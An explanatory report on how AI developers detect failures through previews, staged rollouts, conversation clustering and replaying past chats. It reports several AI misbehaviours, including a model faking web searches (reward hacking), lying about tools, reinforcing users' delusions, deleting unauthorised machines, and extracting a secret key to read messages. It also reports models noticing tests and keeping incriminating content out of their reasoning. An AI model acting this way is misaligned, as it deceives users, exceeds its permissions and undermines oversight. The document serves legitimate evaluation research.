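The failure rate rises about 8.5 times at launch, although the model is unchanged. To predict this rise, the developer weights each newcomer's interaction by 10, because newcomers are ten times as common in public use (50%) as in the preview (5%). The developer weights each practised user's interaction by 50/95, or about 0.53. The preview's 50 newcomer failures then count as 500 and its 9.5 other failures count as 5, for the correct total of 505.

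Reweighting works here because the preview included 50,000 interactions with newcomers. Without them, the developer would have measured 10 failures per million, and the true rate after launch would have been about 50 times higher. Reweighting could not have corrected this estimate, because there would have been no newcomer data to weight.

A preview with only a few newcomers isn't much better. Out of 20,000 interactions, 1,000 would come from newcomers, and there is a 37% chance that none of those would fail, which would leave the reweighted estimate close to zero. If one failed, the estimate would be about right, and if two failed, it would be twice as high as it should be. To estimate the rate of this failure as precisely as a random sample of the public would, the preview needs about ten times as many interactions.

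The newcomers who volunteer must also resemble the newcomers who don't, which is harder to check. A 70-year-old who seeks out experimental software is probably not a typical 70-year-old. Suppose newcomers in the preview encountered the failure only once in 5,000 interactions because they were unusually careful. Reweighting would then predict 105 failures per million, about a fifth of the real number. The developer also has to reweight by a characteristic that affects the failure rate. Reweighting by age may correct very little if the real difference is experience with chatbots.

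### Random users, quotas and longer trials

Random assignment, as in an A/B test, addresses self-selection because the sample includes the impatient, the inexperienced and those who would never have signed up. But the test has to include their questions too, which Google's March test didn't. Random assignment also doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in the A/B test that favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o.

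Developers often combine random assignment with a staged rollout, giving a new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stopping if something goes wrong. On a service with 10 million interactions a day, a 1% stage covers 100,000 a day. The failure in the example would occur about 50 times on the first day, whereas the uncorrected preview would have led the developer to expect six. That difference should be enough to stop the rollout if the developer is counting failures. A one-in-a-million failure would occur about once every ten days at this stage, so a developer that expands after two days will learn little about failures that rare.

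A quiet 1% stage also won't attract the people who try to provoke errors. Publicity might solve this. Microsoft announced Bing's preview loudly, admitted a limited number of people and let them publish whatever they found. If Google had launched AI Overviews with the same publicity but turned them on for a random 1% of Americans, people in that 1% would probably have found some of the absurd answers, and about a hundredth as many searchers would have been exposed to them. Publicity may not be enough, since Google had also announced its Search Labs preview, although a mistake in a product labelled as an experiment is less newsworthy than one in Google Search.

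Quotas let a developer learn efficiently about a group that seldom volunteers. To have a 95% chance of seeing the newcomers' failure at least once, a developer needs about 3,000 interactions with newcomers. It can recruit newcomers directly for those 3,000, or wait for a preview in which they make up 5% of use to reach 60,000 interactions in total. Language and age are convenient categories because developers can often record them, and Google added teenagers and Hindi speakers in stages. Inviting people at random within each category would reduce the problem of the untypical 70-year-old volunteer, although many of those invited will decline.

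Longer trials seem the least useful remedy in these two cases, because the trials were already long. Google's preview lasted a year, and Microsoft had been testing versions of Sydney for more than two years. Microsoft needed to read its own support forum, and Google needed to fix a known weakness more thoroughly or delay the launch until it had. Longer trials do give novelty time to wear off, and they are necessary for detecting harms such as dependence on a chatbot.

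Google doesn't seem to treat its previews as a test that a feature must pass. After the glue episode, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, told staff not to hold back features because of "occasional problems" (Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*, citing CNBC). Google later released AI Mode, a more conversational form of search, to everyone in the US while still sending new features to Labs users first (Google's *AI in Search*).

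A developer that wanted to use a preview to decide whether to launch would have to judge the answers independently of whether users liked them. For common faults, a small sample can be enough. If 11% of claims lack support in the cited pages, a reviewer who checks 100 randomly chosen claims will find 11 unsupported ones on average, and a preview with a few hundred users could supply the claims.

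## What can be learned from the conversations of millions of users?

Once a chatbot is public, its developer has a record of nearly everything people do with it, but the record is far too long to read. At two minutes per conversation, a service with 10 million conversations a day would need about 42,000 full-time readers. So the developer usually learns of a failure only when a user complains, a program flags it or somebody outside the company notices it.

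### How a developer hears of a failure

| Channel | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and complaints | Obvious or annoying faults | Wrong answers that users believe, and flattery they enjoy |
| Classifiers on live traffic | Failures the developer has already defined | Everything else |
| Clustering of conversations | Common patterns nobody thought to look for | One-off cases |
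| Account investigations | Deliberate misuse spread over many conversations | Problems of honest users |
| Journalists and social media | Shocking or funny answers, and harm to people willing to talk | Dull or private failures |
| Incident reports | Failures with a visible consequence | Failures nobody traces to the AI |

Ratings take little effort, and they mark conversations worth studying. When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years (Anthropic, *Is my data used for model training?*, 2026). Investigators look at whole accounts because some abuse is visible only across many conversations. For example, companies trying to copy Claude's abilities often spread their requests over networks of fraudulent accounts (Anthropic, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

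Outsiders can check for failures that users would never report. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, describes a report on a failure that is easy to miss, since parents who never receive an alert don't know they should have received one. Journalists can also ask people what happened after they closed the chat, as in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

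Incident reports show that ordinary software monitoring misses many AI failures. It checks for errors, delays and outages, but a chatbot can give wrong answers promptly and without an error message. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 53% of verifiable public AI incidents as "silent" in this sense. The share among all incidents is probably higher, because silent failures are counted only if somebody notices them.

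### Clio, step by step

Clustering is the one channel designed to find things the developer hasn't thought of. Anthropic described its system in 2024 (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*). Clio turns a large sample of conversations into a map of topics, so that staff can see what people are doing without reading what they wrote:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. It has instructions to leave out private details. Clio computes simpler features, such as the number of messages, directly.
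2. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A further model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
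6. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, which staff can browse or colour by features such as how often Claude refused.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so covering all 10 million conversations from a busy day would cost roughly $4,900. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category. Real conversations are messier. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of those on Claude.ai cover several topics, but Clio assigns each conversation to only one group.

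Clio has found failures that a red team would probably have missed. Some were in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing a monster's combat statistics, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In another case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam operation. Anthropic also ran Clio after it first let Claude operate a computer, in October 2024, because it didn't expect its red teaming to have covered every risk.

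Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is poor at finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and can trace results back to accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

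Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May (Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*). Anthropic ran the studies and gave the researchers descriptions and counts for groups of conversations, but not the conversations themselves.

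*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, found friction in 49.7% of conversations. Both users' unclear requests and Claude's errors caused it, and users tried to get past it in 78.7% of those cases. Among conversations with a task to assess, 56% involved work that would affect other people, be hard to undo or have similarly serious consequences. Claude's ordinary mistakes can therefore cause harm, but many of them are common enough that a small preview would reveal them too.

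The labels behind these figures are hard to check. For each question, Shao and colleagues compared a model's answers with their own on ten public conversations. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the team rewrote the questions until they matched every time. A perfect match on ten new conversations would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, and the team had already used these ten to revise the questions.

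Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes another weakness. If a question asks what went wrong in a conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will report a problem even if there wasn't one. Claude also tends to exaggerate in its descriptions, and may call agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford data because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. It advises researchers to use the groups to understand what kinds of problem occur, and to use fixed categories to measure how often they occur.

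### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI used fixed categories to estimate how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
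|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The rows also describe users, not ChatGPT's failures. Someone who mentions suicide may get a good answer, and people also have such crises without using chatbots.

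OpenAI gives less information about the failures themselves. It estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the share of unsatisfactory answers in real traffic by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but it doesn't give the share before or after. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. These conversations aren't typical of what people send, but a test like this before OpenAI released the earlier version that August would have exposed much of the problem.

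OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. The company learned what to test from public use, but can now run those tests without it. Whether an answer counts as a failure is still partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### When Claude confirms a delusion

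*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked more directly at how a model affects its users. It covered 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers call a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, or their judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. A transcript seldom shows whether that has happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it.

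A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment, and for warning signs such as dependence on Claude. Finally, the team used Clio to group and describe the worrying cases.

Roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some, Claude answered claims of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in some way, compared with under 1% of those about software.

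User ratings would have misled Anthropic. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs up more often than average when Claude's answers had moderate or severe disempowering potential, even when the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average only in cases such as when users regretted acting on Claude's advice. The same data showed these problems becoming more common during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

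The headline rate is less certain than the sample size suggests. Opus's severity ratings were within one level of human raters' over 95% of the time, but a one-level error can make a moderate case count as severe. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, and Opus rated 5% of them as severe, the count of severe cases would be about 50% too high. The first model also discarded slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

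Far fewer than 1.5 million conversations would have been enough to find the failure. At a rate of 0.076%, about 4,000 ordinary conversations would have a 95% chance of including a severe case, and a preview with 10,000 would contain seven or eight. The larger sample was needed to compare subjects and sort the cases into types. A preview would also need users who talk to the model about their troubles, and someone checking for this failure.

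Some findings need a very large sample. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, or at most about five in its sample of 250,000. A smaller study could easily have found none.

Researchers can instead study the worst conversations by starting with people known to have been harmed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports on one such study, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. This method can't show how common the problem is, but researchers don't need access to a company's logs if users share their own.

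### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. The table shows what it would do in one day, across 10 million conversations, depending on how common the failure is.

| Failure rate | Real failures | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
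| 7 in 10,000 | 7,000 | 6,930 | 9,993 | 41% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | About 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

As in automated testing, false alarms about the one-in-a-million failure outnumber real cases by about 1,000 to one. OpenAI points out that doctors screening for rare diseases have the same problem. The monitor is still useful because it reduces the number of full-time readers needed from 42,000 to about 42.

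A second monitor could check the first one's alarms. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about ten false alarms would remain alongside the ten real failures. But two language models tend to make similar mistakes. If the second monitor repeated even 10% of the first one's mistakes, 1,000 false alarms would remain. The Dungeons & Dragons finding from Clio helps because a developer that knows what kind of harmless conversation triggers its classifier can remove many false alarms at once.

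False alarms also distort estimates of how common a failure is. A developer can subtract the false alarms it expects, but it has to know their rate very accurately. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.12% and the developer assumed 0.1%, it would estimate a 0.07% problem at 0.09%, which is tolerable, but the one-in-a-million failure at about 200 in a million. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its mental health figures, but it doesn't publish the error rates outsiders would need to judge how much.

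### What the logs leave out

Even a perfect monitor would miss failures that leave no evidence in the conversations a developer can see:

- Harm often happens after the chat ends. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a minimum, because someone who loses a friend or money may never tell Claude. Hospitals see some of what the logs miss. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of such cases at one medical centre involved people having their first episode of psychosis, which a chatbot company usually can't know.
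- A user who gets a bad answer and leaves for good looks much the same in the logs as one who got what they needed.
- Some harm builds up over many conversations, but Sharma and colleagues could examine only one at a time. OpenAI likewise describes signs of danger that are spread across messages or buried in ordinary talk.
- Developers see much less of what businesses do. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets consumers share their chats to improve Claude and its safeguards, but excludes its business products and API. The 2026 pilot excluded them too.
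- People can run open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download, on their own computers. The developer then gets no logs at all.
- A classifier finds only what someone has told it to look for. In early 2025, OpenAI was searching for fraud but not for distress. Clustering might not have helped, because signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages. If the share of conversations were similar, a sample of 100,000 would contain ten, which is probably too few to form a group.

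The gap in business traffic may be the most serious for agents, since companies give them access to valuable systems. Anthropic has a rule that it retains traffic from its strongest models for 30 days, but by September 2026 it was letting eligible customers use Fable 5 with no data retention until a new arrangement was ready (Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026)). The records will then be stored in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic says it will still be able to detect misuse. It acknowledges that stolen customer credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring.

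### Privacy and control

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, usually without expecting anyone to study what they write. Tamkin and colleagues argue that summaries like Clio's are justified because developers can't anticipate every danger, and without such summaries they would either remain ignorant or have employees read private chats. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the data it planned to publish, and they couldn't identify anyone.

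In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) think the audit was too easy because it didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations in the data. They ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, they could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats. Anthropic replies that a real attacker wouldn't know when Clio was sampling, and that few planted conversations would be picked from so much traffic. The attack did work less often when the copy analysed more chats, but it still shows that instructing models to leave out private details doesn't guarantee privacy.

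Google's system, described in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. Google has used it to study what people ask its image generator for, without looking at individual conversations or images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). But the guarantee also prevents the system from finding a failure that happened to only one person. A developer that wants to find such failures needs a second, more intrusive system, like the one Anthropic uses for safety investigations.

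Outsiders don't have access to that second system, so they depend on companies for evidence about rare failures. The pilot was a real concession, because Anthropic's contracts left the researchers free to publish embarrassing findings and Anthropic released the same data to everyone. But Anthropic chose the partners from groups it already knew, and it removed or edited descriptions covering 3% to 4% of the conversations, partly to hide how users had got round its safeguards. The usual alternative is the public WildChat collection, where researchers can read every conversation. It contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

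Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially because the Imperial team linked one group to a popular open-source tool. A larger minimum will protect users better but hide more of the rare failures from outside researchers.

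## Can past conversations stand in for a new release?

A developer with records of conversations with its last model can test the next one on them before release. In deployment simulation, the developer cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. The user never sees that reply, so a bad one harms nobody. If a frightened teenager or a farmer writing in Amharic has let the developer use their chats, the test can include their requests without anyone having to think of them.

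In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The researchers all work at OpenAI, which now uses the method before launches.

### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
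2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for every kind, and count. The share of replies that fail is the forecast of the failure rate after release.
5. If the developer releases the model, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecast.

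Fixing the instructions in step 4 stops the developer from changing what counts as a failure once it has seen the outcome.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, more than half of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concerned unsafe content, such as harassment or replies that encourage delusions, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing search results. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading. The sample left out business customers, the API, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, so the forecasts provide little evidence about those cases.

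### How accurate were the forecasts?

The replay usually predicted correctly whether a failure would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual tests for unsafe content consist of difficult prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models fail. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the real failure rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

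The comparison slightly understates how well the difficult prompts did. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any prompt, so the result was a tie, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the replay got nine out of ten right and the difficult prompts got seven. Also, only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4, the one release whose outcome the researchers hadn't seen when they made their forecasts. The replay got all four right and the difficult prompts got two.

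Even for GPT-5.4, the team made only some of its forecasts before the launch. It registered a first set in advance, improved the replay after the launch, and registered a second set before looking at the real data. The first set's estimates of failure rates were better than those based on difficult prompts, but a lead that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. For the second set, after corrections to the data, that chance was about 5%.

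Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | Previous model, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
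|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating "facts" the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replay did best on the first row. Lying about tools became three times as common, and OpenAI could have known this before the launch. But the replay also predicted that replies encouraging emotional reliance would become slightly less common, and they became about two and a half times as common. That error is serious because some people who depended on ChatGPT came to harm.

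Overall, the replay did not beat the simplest forecast, that every rate will stay the same. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is *p* and *K* of *N* real replies fail, the penalty is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*. The replay had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. That result depends on a few common failures. Leaving out invented facts would give the replay the lower average penalty, while leaving out lies about tools would make its disadvantage much larger.

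The replay did better than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine, where the changes were small and the no-change forecast was hard to beat. Developers care most about the big changes, but they can't use the replay only for those categories because they don't know in advance which ones they will be.

### Calculator hacking

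GPT-5.1 introduced a failure that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developer wanted.

According to Williams and colleagues, an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed this before GPT-5.1's release. The behaviour was absent from the older model's conversations, but they included the kinds of request that triggered it in the new model. Replaying old user messages can therefore reveal failures that the older model didn't have.

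But the researchers ran this audit after OpenAI already knew about the failure. Calculator hacking was also the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, which made it easier to find. It was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so the method missed none that they knew of. But one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any detection rate, and the researchers call this limited evidence.

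The same failure produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The replay suggested that OpenAI had nearly eliminated calculator hacking, but it had become three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because people ask the new model different things. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Apart from chance, any difference between the failure rate in this replay and the real one must come from the replay itself. They then measured the effect of changed user behaviour by comparing the replay's failure rate with the rate in GPT-5.4's replies to older conversations from GPT-5.2.

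Suppose a failure occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives 20, so the replay environment halves the rate. Replaying the old model's conversations gives 30, so the older requests raise the rate by a factor of 1.5. The forecast of 30 is too low by a factor of only 1.3 because the two errors partly cancel.

For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team had generated replies with software that differed from the real product's, and it says it has since fixed this. That is encouraging because a developer can fix errors caused by its own software, even though it can't control how the public's questions change over time.

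User behaviour may not always have such a small effect. Successive GPT-5 models did much the same things, so people had little reason to change how they used them. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. Failure rates also shifted from week to week while the same model was in use, often by more than they shifted between one model and the next, so the researchers suspect they should have used only the most recent conversations.

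### Do models recognise a replay?

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A replayed conversation should look more natural to the model, because a real person wrote the messages for their own reasons.

To check, Williams and colleagues gave one copy of GPT-5.2 a record of another copy's work and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests. These were easy to spot because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". It also labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. For replayed conversations, the figure was 5.1%, according to OpenAI.

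Besides asking the model whether it was being tested, the researchers searched its written reasoning for unprompted mentions of being tested. The model said it was undergoing an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of the traditional alignment tests, but only 0.018% of real conversations. It also reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of those tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

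### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's past sessions are harder to replay because the agent acts on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may have run hundreds of commands that depended on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the agent's tools by making up a plausible result for each command. This simulator can look at what happened in the original session, run code in a copy of the files from that time, search a database of past commands and results, and read some live services without changing them. The team tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model saw the real continuation and the simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6%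 of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

Realism scores have been a little lower in later use. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42% of the time. The judge was a newer model, so the simulator hadn't necessarily become worse.

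The GPT-5.6 replay correctly warned that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. However, some of the replayed sessions came from staff using a nearly finished version of Sol, so the forecast was not based only on an older model's conversations.

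OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by GPT-6 Astra, compared with 73 by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, but the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

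But Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness more often, in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Excluding those tasks only removes cases where the awareness appeared in the written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it.

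This also weakens the grading, because the graders rely on written reasoning to tell a lie from an honest mistake. Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's authors, told Transformer, a news site about AI, that he was deeply worried by the decline and saw no good substitute for this kind of monitoring.

### Use in launch decisions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still called the method experimental and acknowledged significant biases in some estimates. By July, OpenAI was reporting forecasts that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase didn't materially change the model's risk and released the model. The replay also showed no calculator hacking, but that result is less reassuring because an earlier replay missed most of it.

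OpenAI has been less consistent about checking its forecasts after release. It had changed the replay so much since April that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened, and it promised to prioritize such comparisons in future. The alignment chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card covers replays of staff coding and doesn't revisit the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.6. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a replication. Outsiders can't easily check a forecast against real use without help, because only a developer has the private records needed.

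### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outsiders can at least make their own forecasts from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) compiled it by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share what they wrote. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though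 that difference could be due to chance.

WildChat can also reveal failures specific to a new model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use. So a trusted tester with early access to GPT-5.1 might have caught the failure without seeing any of OpenAI's records. The tester would have needed permission to send the model many messages and enough time to examine the replies.

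The collection is much less useful for agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work as for the rest. About 67% of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Public data also lets researchers compare models from different companies, which can't share their users' chats with one another. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to look for misaligned behaviour in the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes conversations to test for behaviour such as deception. The two methods ranked the models in the same order in 53 of 55 pairs.

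It is odd that such ordinary chats match a test designed to expose dangerous behaviour. Models that do badly in everyday conversation may also behave worst when much is at stake, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

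### What a replay leaves out

A replay can't show a failure that is too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. New kinds of failure have to be more common than that to be found reliably. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. For them to be confident that it would appear that often, it had to occur in about one in 35,000 conversations. A service with 10 million conversations a day could therefore have a new failure almost 300 times a day, and the audit might still miss it. A developer can replay more conversations, or use extreme-value forecasting for failures it can already name, but OpenAI says that replays aren't a substitute for red teaming.

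A replay also can't include requests that people will make only once the new model exists. If a new model can run a business for a week, people will give it jobs they never gave its predecessor. The bigger the advance, the less the old conversations resemble the new ones, so this limit is most severe for the models that most need testing.

The user in a replay also can't react to what the new model writes. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. That is plausible for failures that show in a single reply. A replay of March 2025 conversations would probably have exposed the flattery in April's GPT-4o update, if someone had thought to grade it or the audit had detected it. But a replay is less informative about a user who is beginning to develop a delusion. If the old model responded sensibly, the recorded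 conversation stays calm, and the new model writes only one reply before the replay ends. Even if that reply is slightly too encouraging, the replay can't show what the user would have believed after another month of such replies.

Finally, the method needs conversations from an earlier public release. OpenAI could replay GPT-5.2's conversations only because millions of people had already used the model and encountered its failures. A company launching its first chatbot has nothing of its own to replay, and one that stopped releasing models to the public would have to rely on increasingly outdated conversations. The WildChat results suggest that old conversations would remain useful for ordinary chat for a few years, with a moderate loss of accuracy. They would probably stop being useful much sooner for agents, whose work is changing much faster.

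## How could limited access be designed to find more?

A developer without recent public conversations to replay has to get more out of its testers, and it can do so by choosing people who use the model in different ways. Suppose it has 40 testers for four weeks, and its model has 100 failures. Sixty of these tend to appear in the kind of work engineers do, and the other 40 only in other uses, such as asking for advice about a divorce or writing in Amharic. Each tester has a 10% chance of finding any particular failure in the kind of use they know. Forty engineers would find about 59 failures, but 20 engineers and 20 people who know the other uses would find about 88. This is because the first 20 engineers would find 53 of the 60 engineering failures on average, so another 20 engineers would add only about six.

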